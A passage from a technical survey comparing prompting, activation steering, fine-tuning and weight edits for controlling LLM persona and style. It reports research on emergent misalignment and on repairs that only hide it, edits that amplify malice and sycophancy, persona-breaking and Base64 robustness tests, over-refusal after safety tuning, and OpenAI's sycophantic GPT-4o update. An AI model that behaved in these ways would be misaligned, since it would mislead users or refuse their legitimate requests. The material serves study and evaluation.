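The main objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Training that searches thousands of dimensions for a direction with a strange effect may find one that the model never uses when it processes ordinary text. A vector computed from the average difference between warm and neutral replies at least comes from activations that the model produced itself.

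Hewitt replies that averages in such high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and sees no reason to call them more natural than vectors from gradient descent. The gradient descent vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be truly linear.

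The reply does not fully answer the objection, because a vector can steer well without matching anything the model normally represents. The experiments prove that some directions behave very non-linearly, but not that ordinary persona vectors often do. A developer who has tested a warmth vector at strength 1 still can't infer from linearity alone what it will do at strength 3 or when combined with a formality vector, so each strength and combination that a product will use needs its own test.

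## Experiments that change a model's weights

Fine-tuning builds an attribute into the model, so the developer doesn't have to request it in the prompt or run extra software alongside the model. The change affects every conversation. Fine-tuning can also alter attributes the developer didn't mean to change, and it has produced some of the best-documented side effects in the field.

### Examples, rewards and comparisons

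In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example replies and adjusts the weights to make them more likely. For a prompt u and an example reply x, training reduces −log q(x | u), where q is the model being trained. This loss is 4.6 when the model gives the example a probability of 0.01 and 3.9 when it gives 0.02. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, including their length, opinions and mistakes.

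Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example replies. The model writes replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the standard recipe, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores new replies.

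Many of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save computation. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them.

### The target of training with a reward

Training on the reward alone would ruin a model even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy is then to produce only the single highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model p, and maximise

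average reward − β KL(q ‖ p)

The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible q is

q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward, and Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best q, rewrite the objective as

β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative. It is zero only when q equals q*.

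If the reward is the logarithm of the verifier's score, log φₐ(x), and β is 1, the optimum becomes p(x) φₐ(x) divided by its sum over all texts, because exp(log φₐ(x)) is φₐ(x). This is the exact conditional distribution, so training can have the same target as rejection sampling. The table applies several rewards to the earlier example of three replies with politeness scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

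| Training objective | Rude reply | Middling reply | Polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log of the score, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Log of the score, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The score itself, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| The score itself, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A developer who uses the raw score as the reward therefore trains the model toward a different distribution, whose effect may be weaker or stronger than that of exact conditioning, depending on β.

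Korbak and colleagues write that training can go wrong because the target misstates what people want or because the trained model falls short of the target. The formula helps only with choosing the target. By the softmax argument, every text also remains possible after training, so training can't guarantee that the model follows a yes-or-no rule.

The KL penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not raise the true reward. Stopping training early worked about as well.

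### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Its starting assumption is that the chance of people preferring one reply over another depends on the difference between their rewards. The formula for q* can be rearranged to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r(x) = β log [q*(x) / p(x)] + β log Z

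Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. For a prompt u with a chosen reply x⁺ and a rejected reply x⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log [q(x⁺ | u) / p(x⁺ | u)] − β log [q(x⁻ | u) / p(x⁻ | u)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training reduces the average of this loss over all pairs.

Before training, q equals p and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one. The value inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

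A weakness of this loss is that it can be just as low when both replies become less likely. If the chosen reply becomes half as likely and the rejected reply an eighth as likely, the loss is also 0.626. The lost probability goes to texts that appear in neither column of the training data. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says its practical importance is still unclear.

DPO can nevertheless control a simple attribute well, as Weng and colleagues found when they used it to reduce toxicity in Gemma-2B.

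### Training for safe answers

Safety training needs rules for how the model should behave as well as a reward. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, the developer writes these rules as a set of principles. The model criticises and revises its own replies using a principle, and the revisions become training examples. A model then compares pairs of replies according to the principles, and its choices replace some of the human comparisons in reinforcement learning.

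Anthropic and OpenAI have since published longer documents describing how their models should behave. Lambert argues that such documents let outsiders distinguish intended behaviour from accidents of training. But outsiders can learn little from them about how hard a company has tried to make its models comply.

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so a safety score can improve just because a model refuses more. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, saw a milder form of this when they fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on a small set of safe replies. Updating all the weights made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also made them often refuse harmless ones. Their scores on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions dropped sharply, especially Mistral's. The smallest form of LoRA hardly changed either model's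 behaviour. Developers therefore need to measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

A better reward can also give credit for the safe part of an answer. Suppose a user asks where to buy steroids, and the developer multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an illegal seller | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
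| Explains the risks and how a doctor might help | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on refusals alone would score the last two replies equally or even favour the blunt one, whereas the product favours the reply that helps as much as is safe. OpenAI introduced this kind of training, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It makes verification harder, because the verifier has to judge whether the details in a partial answer are dangerous instead of just recognising a refusal.

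### Character training

Character training uses the same methods to give a model a stable persona. Anthropic first used it for Claude 3 in 2024. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, has outlined the procedure, as Lambert recounts. Researchers list traits, and the model writes user messages that are relevant to those traits. It then writes several replies to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the traits. People check how each trait changes the model's behaviour, but they don't write the training data.

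Companies have not published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built the first open version and used it to train 11 personas into three models with four to eight billion weights. The personas included a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. Training had three stages:

1. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each persona. One statement for the humorous persona says that it isn't afraid to tease gently.
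2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO used the larger model's replies as the chosen ones and the smaller model's as the rejected ones.
3. The resulting model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography of itself, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts completed the training.

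The last stage is meant to add details of character that the constitution doesn't mention.

Because questionnaires are unreliable, Maiya and colleagues tested which traits the models chose to adopt. They told a model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without naming it. A judge then inferred the choice from the model's reply. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training for the loving persona, so the models had moved towards much the same character. Traits opposed to the persona also became rarer, although the constitutions described only desired behaviour.

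The researchers then tried to break the personas by adding instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They used a classifier to predict the persona from each reply. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to answering as the ordinary assistant. Trained personas held up best on average. Activation steering came close in two of the models but did poorly in Qwen 2.5.

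Another test began each conversation with a reply from the original, untrained model. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. This is a demanding test because the text so far shows the wrong character. The F1 scores for identifying the persona in the second reply were:

| Training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
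| All stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written texts therefore made the personas considerably more stable. But results from two turns are weak evidence of stability in hundred-turn conversations, where prompted personas fade.

The evidence on quality is weaker. GLM 4.5 Air, acting as judge, rated the trained models' replies more coherent than steered replies in 78% to 94% of comparisons, but it had also written the chosen replies for training, so it may have favoured a style close to its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human ratings.

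They also report that training did not reduce general ability, except for the malicious persona, but some scores fell with other personas too. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors were about 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's other scores held steady or rose with these two personas, but Llama 3.1 lost about three points on three of the five tests with the flourishing persona.

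### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

A loss of accuracy would be a serious side effect in a companion or medical chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested for it in five models, from an eight-billion-weight Llama to GPT-4o. They trained the models on real chatbot conversations, with the replies rewritten in a warmer style but with the same content. The training set was small, with 1,617 conversations according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

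The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and it was 11 points when users stated a false belief. A developer who ran only standard tests would have missed the problem. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, apart from a drop in general knowledge for the smallest model, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

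To check whether fine-tuning itself raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points and in some cases fell by as much as 13. This supports their conclusion that warmth caused the additional errors, although the cold replies may differ from the warm ones in ways other than warmth.

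Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used a different control, in which the replies kept their original wording, and a training set about ten times as large. The table shows the share of correct answers for the original model, the model trained on unchanged replies and the model trained on warm ones.

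| Model | Common misconceptions: original / unchanged / warm | Trivia: original / unchanged / warm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 74% / 65% / 65% | 66% / 64% / 60% |
| Qwen3 | 82% / 73% / 76% | 54% / 49% / 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% / 70% / 71% | 49% / 35% / 44% |

Training on unchanged replies lowered scores on the misconceptions test at least as much as training on warm replies did. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because long chats differ from the test's short factual questions. On trivia, however, training on warm replies lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by four points more than training on unchanged replies did.

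They also built two versions of a smaller training set from tasks like those in the tests. One was warm throughout, and the other varied the tone, for example with direct replies for mathematics and firm ones for users who were wrong. Training on the warm version left Llama's scores for misconceptions and trivia unchanged. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27% with the warm version and to 42% with the varied one. Honesty was also lower with the warm version in the other two models.

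The paper's title therefore overstates the result. Some of the lost accuracy can come from unsuitable training data, so developers should always include a control with an unchanged tone. But uniform warmth still made models less honest than a tone suited to the task. Most of these scores come from plain questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effects when users were sad or mistaken.

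### Narrow training that changes the whole persona

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, the effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. The cause was evidently what the code implied about the writer's character, rather than the code alone.

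Later studies have reproduced the effect in many models, but its size is hard to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including the smallest form of LoRA. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced it, but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied across test questions. They could use the model's activations before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get bad answers, which suggests that the starting model influences how the misalignment spreads.

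Researchers disagree about why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. One theory is that models learn many characters during pre-training, some of them malicious, and that narrow training strengthens a malicious one. There is good causal evidence for this theory. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

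*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four models. Misaligned training strengthened features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those associated with safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. Synthetic questions and answers reliably caused misalignment, but human-written documents with the same content did not.

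A competing theory is that the broad change is easier to find in training than the narrow one. Both theories can be true, since the broad change might be easier to find because the model already has a malicious persona.

### Remedies that hide the problem

In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples at first seemed to undo the damage almost at once. The researchers later traced most of this rapid recovery to differences in reply length. After correcting for length, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

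*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a more worrying finding by Dubiński and colleagues, who tried three ways to counter misalignment. They tried mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction. With each method, the misalignment did not show up in general tests but still appeared on prompts that resembled the training data. Developers should therefore include such prompts when testing a repaired model.

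Intervening during training seems more promising than repairing the model later. Removing the persona directions worked only while the model was learning, and editing the finished weights left the underlying disposition in place. Preventative steering with persona vectors also intervenes during training.

Developers can also screen the data before training, but checking each example individually for harmful content may not be enough. If every example contained a small, plausible mistake, each one might pass the screen, yet together they could suggest that the writer was careless or malicious.

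### Turning a steering vector into a weight change

A developer can also edit the weights directly, without training. Recent methods start from a steering vector and build its effect into the weights, so the model runs on ordinary software at its usual speed.

The edits use a simple piece of algebra. Part of a model multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W. Let v be a steering vector scaled to a length of 1 and k another list of numbers. The edit replaces W with W + λvkᵀ, so the output changes from Wh to

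Wh + λ(k · h)v

The output moves along v by an amount that depends on the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector for every input.

Sun and colleagues choose k so that the edit acts on inputs for which the component already contributes to the attribute. Suppose v is (1, 0) and W turns (a, b) into (2a + b, b). Their rule then makes k proportional to (2, 1). With λ = 0.1, the edit changes the output for (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (2.2, 0), so the component's contribution along v grows by 10%. The output for (1, −2) stays at (0, −2) because the component contributed nothing along v.

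Steer2Edit also chooses a separate λ for each attention head and neuron. It strengthens those that usually push towards the attribute, weakens those that usually push against it and leaves the rest alone. With performance on other tasks held equal, it beat the best of three steering methods by an average of 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. Safety here means refusing harmful requests disguised by automated attacks. The useful edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, which fits Izawa and colleagues' finding that three heads carried much of a persona.

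Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, edit whole matrices instead of individual heads and neurons. They choose k from the main directions of the existing matrix, with signs chosen so that the average input moves the output towards the trait. They scale the change to the size of the original matrix, so the same strength setting can work for every layer. The table shows how strongly Llama 3.1 expressed three traits, as scored from 0 to 100 by a model judge. The last column gives the scores for an edit derived from a fine-tuned copy of the model. For each method, they chose the strongest setting that kept coherence at 70 or above.

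| Trait | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 89.6 |

General knowledge scores stayed within 0.2 points of the original for the training-free edits, while Steer2Edit lowered them by more than four points.

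Most developers would rather suppress these traits than amplify them. To test suppression, Perin and colleagues reversed the edits and prompted the model to show each trait. The sycophancy score fell from 92.1 to 14.6 with their method, 5.3 with Steer2Edit and 53.7 with steering. The comparison may be unfair to steering, because they reused the strengths that had worked best for amplifying the traits.

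Adding all three reversed edits brought every trait score below 2 in Llama without lowering its mathematics score. In Qwen 2.5, the same combination also suppressed the traits, but the mathematics score fell from 78.5% to 69.6%. Edits that combine well for the traits can therefore still interfere with other abilities. Perin and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking edit may also weaken safety training, a change that knowledge and mathematics scores would not show.

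## Experiments that compare the methods on the same tasks

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of control, or compared a new method with older ones on tasks chosen by the new method's inventors. To find out which kind works best, researchers have to run them all on the same models and requests, and tune the strength of each method. A fair comparison also measures side effects and includes a well-written prompt, because most developers would otherwise use one.

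### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared prompting, three kinds of fine-tuning and eight ways of steering activations on two Gemma 2 models, one with two billion weights and one with nine billion. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. The 500 concepts came from a feature dictionary, a set of features that a sparse autoencoder finds and another program labels with short descriptions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features.

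Each method that needed training used 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The steered models answered ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result.

A model judge gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 for its expression of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (r) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

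3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and the model writes a fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply scores 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. If the paragraph mentioned pancakes in passing, its relevance might rise to 1 and its harmonic mean to 1.5.

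The table shows average overall scores for interventions at layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger one.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Feature from the dictionary | 0.177 | 0.191 |
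| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.108 |

Prompting and fine-tuning did best overall, although prompting had a clear lead only on the larger model. The categories also overlap. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it trains small edits to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

Linear probes did poorly at steering, even though they were among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Adding a direction that separates texts with and without an attribute to a model's activations doesn't necessarily produce that attribute in the output.

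### Trained vectors catch up

RePS, a later method, trains its vectors on pairs of replies with and without the concept, much as DPO trains a model's weights. It scored higher than prompting on the smaller Gemma model (0.756) but lower on the larger one (0.892).

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained the vector's strength together with its direction, so no one has to search for a good strength afterwards. They also tried adding the vector at only four tokens in the prompt and none in the reply. They then tested the controlled models on school mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the AxBench score followed by the share of problems solved.

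| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – / 79% | – / 93% | – / 97% |
| Prompting | 0.70 / 61% | 1.08 / 89% | 1.06 / 93% |
| Vector at every token | 0.77 / 6% | 0.89 / 4% | 0.98 / 7% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.80 / 50% | 0.91 / 67% | 1.10 / 79% |

The four-token vector scored higher than prompting on two of the three models, though its lead on Qwen is small and was measured on 100 concepts instead of 500. It also reduced accuracy more than prompting did on every model. The vector applied at every token left the models almost unable to do mathematics. Its AxBench score does not reflect this, because a reply can be fluent and relevant and still contain the wrong answer.

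### SteerScope and the cost of efficacy

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a wider test called SteerScope and published it in October 2026. It covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models. There are 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the replies express the concept, and eleven measure side effects:

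- relevance and fluency;
- language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and the following of precise instructions;
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias;
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

The other three metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

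To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each metric by the width of its scale and average the eleven results. If relevance falls from 1.8 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2, it contributes a loss of 0.1. An improvement counts as a negative loss.

On both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger combined side effects. The strongest competitor to prompting was A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by steering every layer with a strength that varies by token. On the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the side-effect scores by an average of 12% of each scale.

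This result doesn't depend much on how one weighs the side effects. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both efficacy and combined side effects. With weights drawn evenly from all the possibilities, another method did so in fewer than 0.2% of draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, one did so in 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might find a better method than prompting.

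However, A-PSR reached levels of efficacy that the main prompt did not, and a developer may accept its side effects to get them. This trade-off is clearest in the test of other languages. Each figure below is a change from the uncontrolled larger model, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Measure | English: prompting | English: A-PSR | Other languages: prompting | Other languages: A-PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
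| Gain in concept expression | 1.08 | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gain in AxBench score | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.13 |

A-PSR lost three to five times as much relevance as prompting but still had a higher AxBench score, because that score is a harmonic mean of three ratings. A prompted reply that leaves out the concept scores 0, however good it is otherwise. A steered reply that includes the concept but drifts from the question can have ratings of 2, 1 and 2, which give a score of 1.5. Raising a few replies above zero easily outweighs a modest loss of relevance in many others. The AxBench score also leaves out mathematics, bias and refusals, which SteerScope counts, so steering can beat prompting on AxBench and still have a worse balance of efficacy and side effects.

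Changing a prompt's wording can also raise concept expression while lowering relevance. SteerScope's second prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. In English, it raised concept expression on the larger model by 1.45 points, slightly more than A-PSR did, and lowered relevance by 0.51. A comparison that uses only one prompt may therefore understate the range of results prompting can produce.

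The choice of layer and the amount of training data affect the ranking. Methods that steer one layer always used layer 20, about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model. In AxBench, the two strongest steering methods did noticeably better on that model at layer 10, so SteerScope may underrate single-layer methods on it. In a separate test with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, prompting had a higher AxBench score than A-PSR on both models.

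### General manner and exact wording

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how control changes as requests become more specific and leave the model fewer options. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has three levels of specificity in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features. For enthusiasm, level 1 asks for high enthusiasm, level 2 for celebratory emphasis and level 3 for the word "hooray". For autonomy, level 3 requires the phrase "self-authored".

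A model judge again rated concept, relevance and fluency, this time from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic mean of these ratings for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three pairs of examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
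| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

At level 1, both kinds of vector matched prompting. They fell behind at level 2, although RePS beat both prompts on personality at that level, scoring 3.48 against 3.21 and 3.27. At level 3, the simpler vector achieved almost nothing. The results for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were similar, except that the prompt with examples clearly beat the vectors at level 1 too.

Level 3 consists of rule-based constraints, so its results are weak evidence about semantic attributes. A developer who needs the word "hooray" can ask for it and search the finished text. Warmth, formality and most other attributes of style and persona belong to levels 1 and 2, where the gap between the methods is much smaller. This difference between literal and semantic attributes may partly explain why prompting did so well in AxBench, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions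 in their feature dictionary often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found one of the widest gaps in this literature between prompting and steering. It tested five requirements on three models with eight or nine billion weights. The replies had to be in lower case, consist of one sentence, contain no commas, end with a question or end with "Hope this helps!" Prompting succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, and the best steering method on each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time. No steering method ever produced the "Hope this helps!" ending. Because a program can check all five requirements, the results are strong evidence against using steering to enforce rules, but weak evidence about tone or character.

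### Decisions with consequences

RealControlBench also tests agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Given a request and a list of tools, the model should call the right tool, ask for missing information or explain that no tool fits. If a user wants to book a flight but gives no date, follow-up success requires the model to ask for the date and then make the booking once the user supplies it.

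On Qwen3-8B, steering along the direction in which the example activations varied most got 42.00% of first decisions right, compared with 40.50% for prompting. A test of first decisions alone would therefore have ranked steering above prompting. But steering's follow-up success was only 16.25%, against 24.50% for prompting, possibly because the vector keeps pushing the model towards its first kind of response after the situation has changed. Prompting had the highest follow-up success on the other two models as well, at 21% against 4% for the best steering method on Llama 3.1 and 45% against 27% on Gemma 2.

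Steering did slightly better than prompting on longer tasks, where the agent works through several turns and each tool call changes the state of the system. On Qwen, the best steering method completed 10.5% of the 600 conversations and prompting completed 9.5%, a difference of six conversations. The figures were 7% and 4.7% on Llama, and 1.2% and 1% on Gemma, where the difference was one conversation. Even the best method failed about nine times in ten, so these results reflect the weakness of the models more than the choice of control method.

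Cai and colleagues measured one attribute of style, the length of written reasoning. A prompt for brevity shortened Llama's reasoning by 30% and lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 51% to 47%. The steering method that shortened it most did worse on both measures, shortening it by 23% and lowering accuracy to 34%.

### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile instructions

A product usually runs at one fixed strength while its users write all sorts of messages. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested each method at a single strength, chosen on separate data. To pass, a method had to have a reliable effect on ordinary inputs, cause little loss of general ability, and keep its effect when the prompt changed. The changes included added role descriptions, different templates and questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

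Ding and colleagues report results on all three gates for refusal, using two steering methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the first gate, which is strict because a method must meet standards for its final level, its improvement and its consistency all at once. CAA failed it on the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 even though it raised the share of answers that showed the intended behaviour from 66% to 78%. CAA passed the second gate on all four models, while the other method, which steers selected attention heads, failed it on all four.

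Seven of the eight combinations failed the third gate, but this is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems. The gate depends on the worst result, which came from Base64 in all eight cases. These small, older models probably couldn't decode the questions, and without decoding them they couldn't favor one answer over another. New roles and templates changed the average probability of the intended refusal answer by between −0.05 and +0.13, so they sometimes strengthened the effect. The study has no prompting baseline and uses multiple-choice questions instead of free text.

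Bao and colleagues included prompting in a test of hostile instructions, in which a language model added demands to suppress the target concept to the user's request. Vectors applied at every token resisted these demands best, and prompting worst. This resistance has a drawback, because a vector applies equally to a user who is trying to break a safety measure and to one who reasonably asks a cheerful chatbot to be serious for a moment.

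### Models, concepts and judges

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so all of these comparisons used openly available models, none with more than 32 billion weights. This makes it hard to predict how the methods would compare in the largest commercial models. In AxBench, prompting scored about half as high again on the larger Gemma model as on the smaller one, while most steering methods barely changed. This suggests that prompting gains more as models get better at following instructions. But in Bao and colleagues' experiment, the trained vectors scored higher on the 32-billion-weight Qwen than on the larger Gemma, while prompting did not.

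AxBench and SteerScope also share a list of concepts that differs from what most developers want. For example, few developers need a chatbot to mention a bridge in every reply. Adding an unrelated topic almost always makes an answer less relevant, while a formal answer can be as relevant as an informal one. The side effects measured on these concepts may therefore be larger than those of controlling style. SteerEval's concepts are closer to what developers need, but it has only eight per level in each domain and tests them one at a time in single replies.

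The scores also depend on model judges. To check the AxBench judge, five people each rated 30 steered replies. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with theirs, and theirs correlated at 0.57 with one another. Averages over thousands of replies can still separate methods whose scores are far apart, such as prompting and simple vectors on the larger Gemma model, but they are less reliable for ranking methods a few hundredths of a point apart. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies in AxBench and also wrote the training examples that expressed the concepts. If it gives higher ratings to text in its own style, this should have helped fine-tuning and trained vectors more than prompting, so it is unlikely to explain prompting's lead.

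### Prompting or activation steering

On this evidence, a developer should start with a carefully written prompt, because prompting needs no training data and gave the best balance of efficacy and side effects in the widest comparison. *AxBench*'s lead author, Wu (2025), likewise recommends in *On representation steering* that every study of steering begin with a prompting baseline.

Wu also questions the common argument that steering needs much less memory and computation than prompting. A 100-token system prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory that a typical seven-billion-weight model uses to store a 4,096-token conversation, while a steering vector takes up about 0.02%. The prompt adds well under 1% to the computation. Steering therefore saves only a small share of the total, and that share shrinks as conversations get longer.

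Steering is worth the extra work when a developer needs something a prompt cannot provide, such as a strength that can be adjusted in small steps, a stronger effect than any tested prompt produces, or resistance to users who try to override the instructions. Trained vectors are then the better choice, because vectors computed as simple differences of averages came close to prompting only for broad attributes such as enthusiasm. Steering might also keep a persona steady over a hundred turns, where prompted personas fade, but none of these benchmarks tested that.

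## Evidence from deployed products and their users

The comparative experiments used openly available models and mostly scored single replies. Commercial chatbots run on larger models and hold long conversations with hundreds of millions of people, so their use can reveal failures that no benchmark covers. Companies have published accounts of several such failures, including details about training and instructions that outsiders could not otherwise know. But a company often changes several things at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to isolate, and it has a reason to present its mistakes favourably.

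### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. The update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

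OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined several signals, such as whether a reply was correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.
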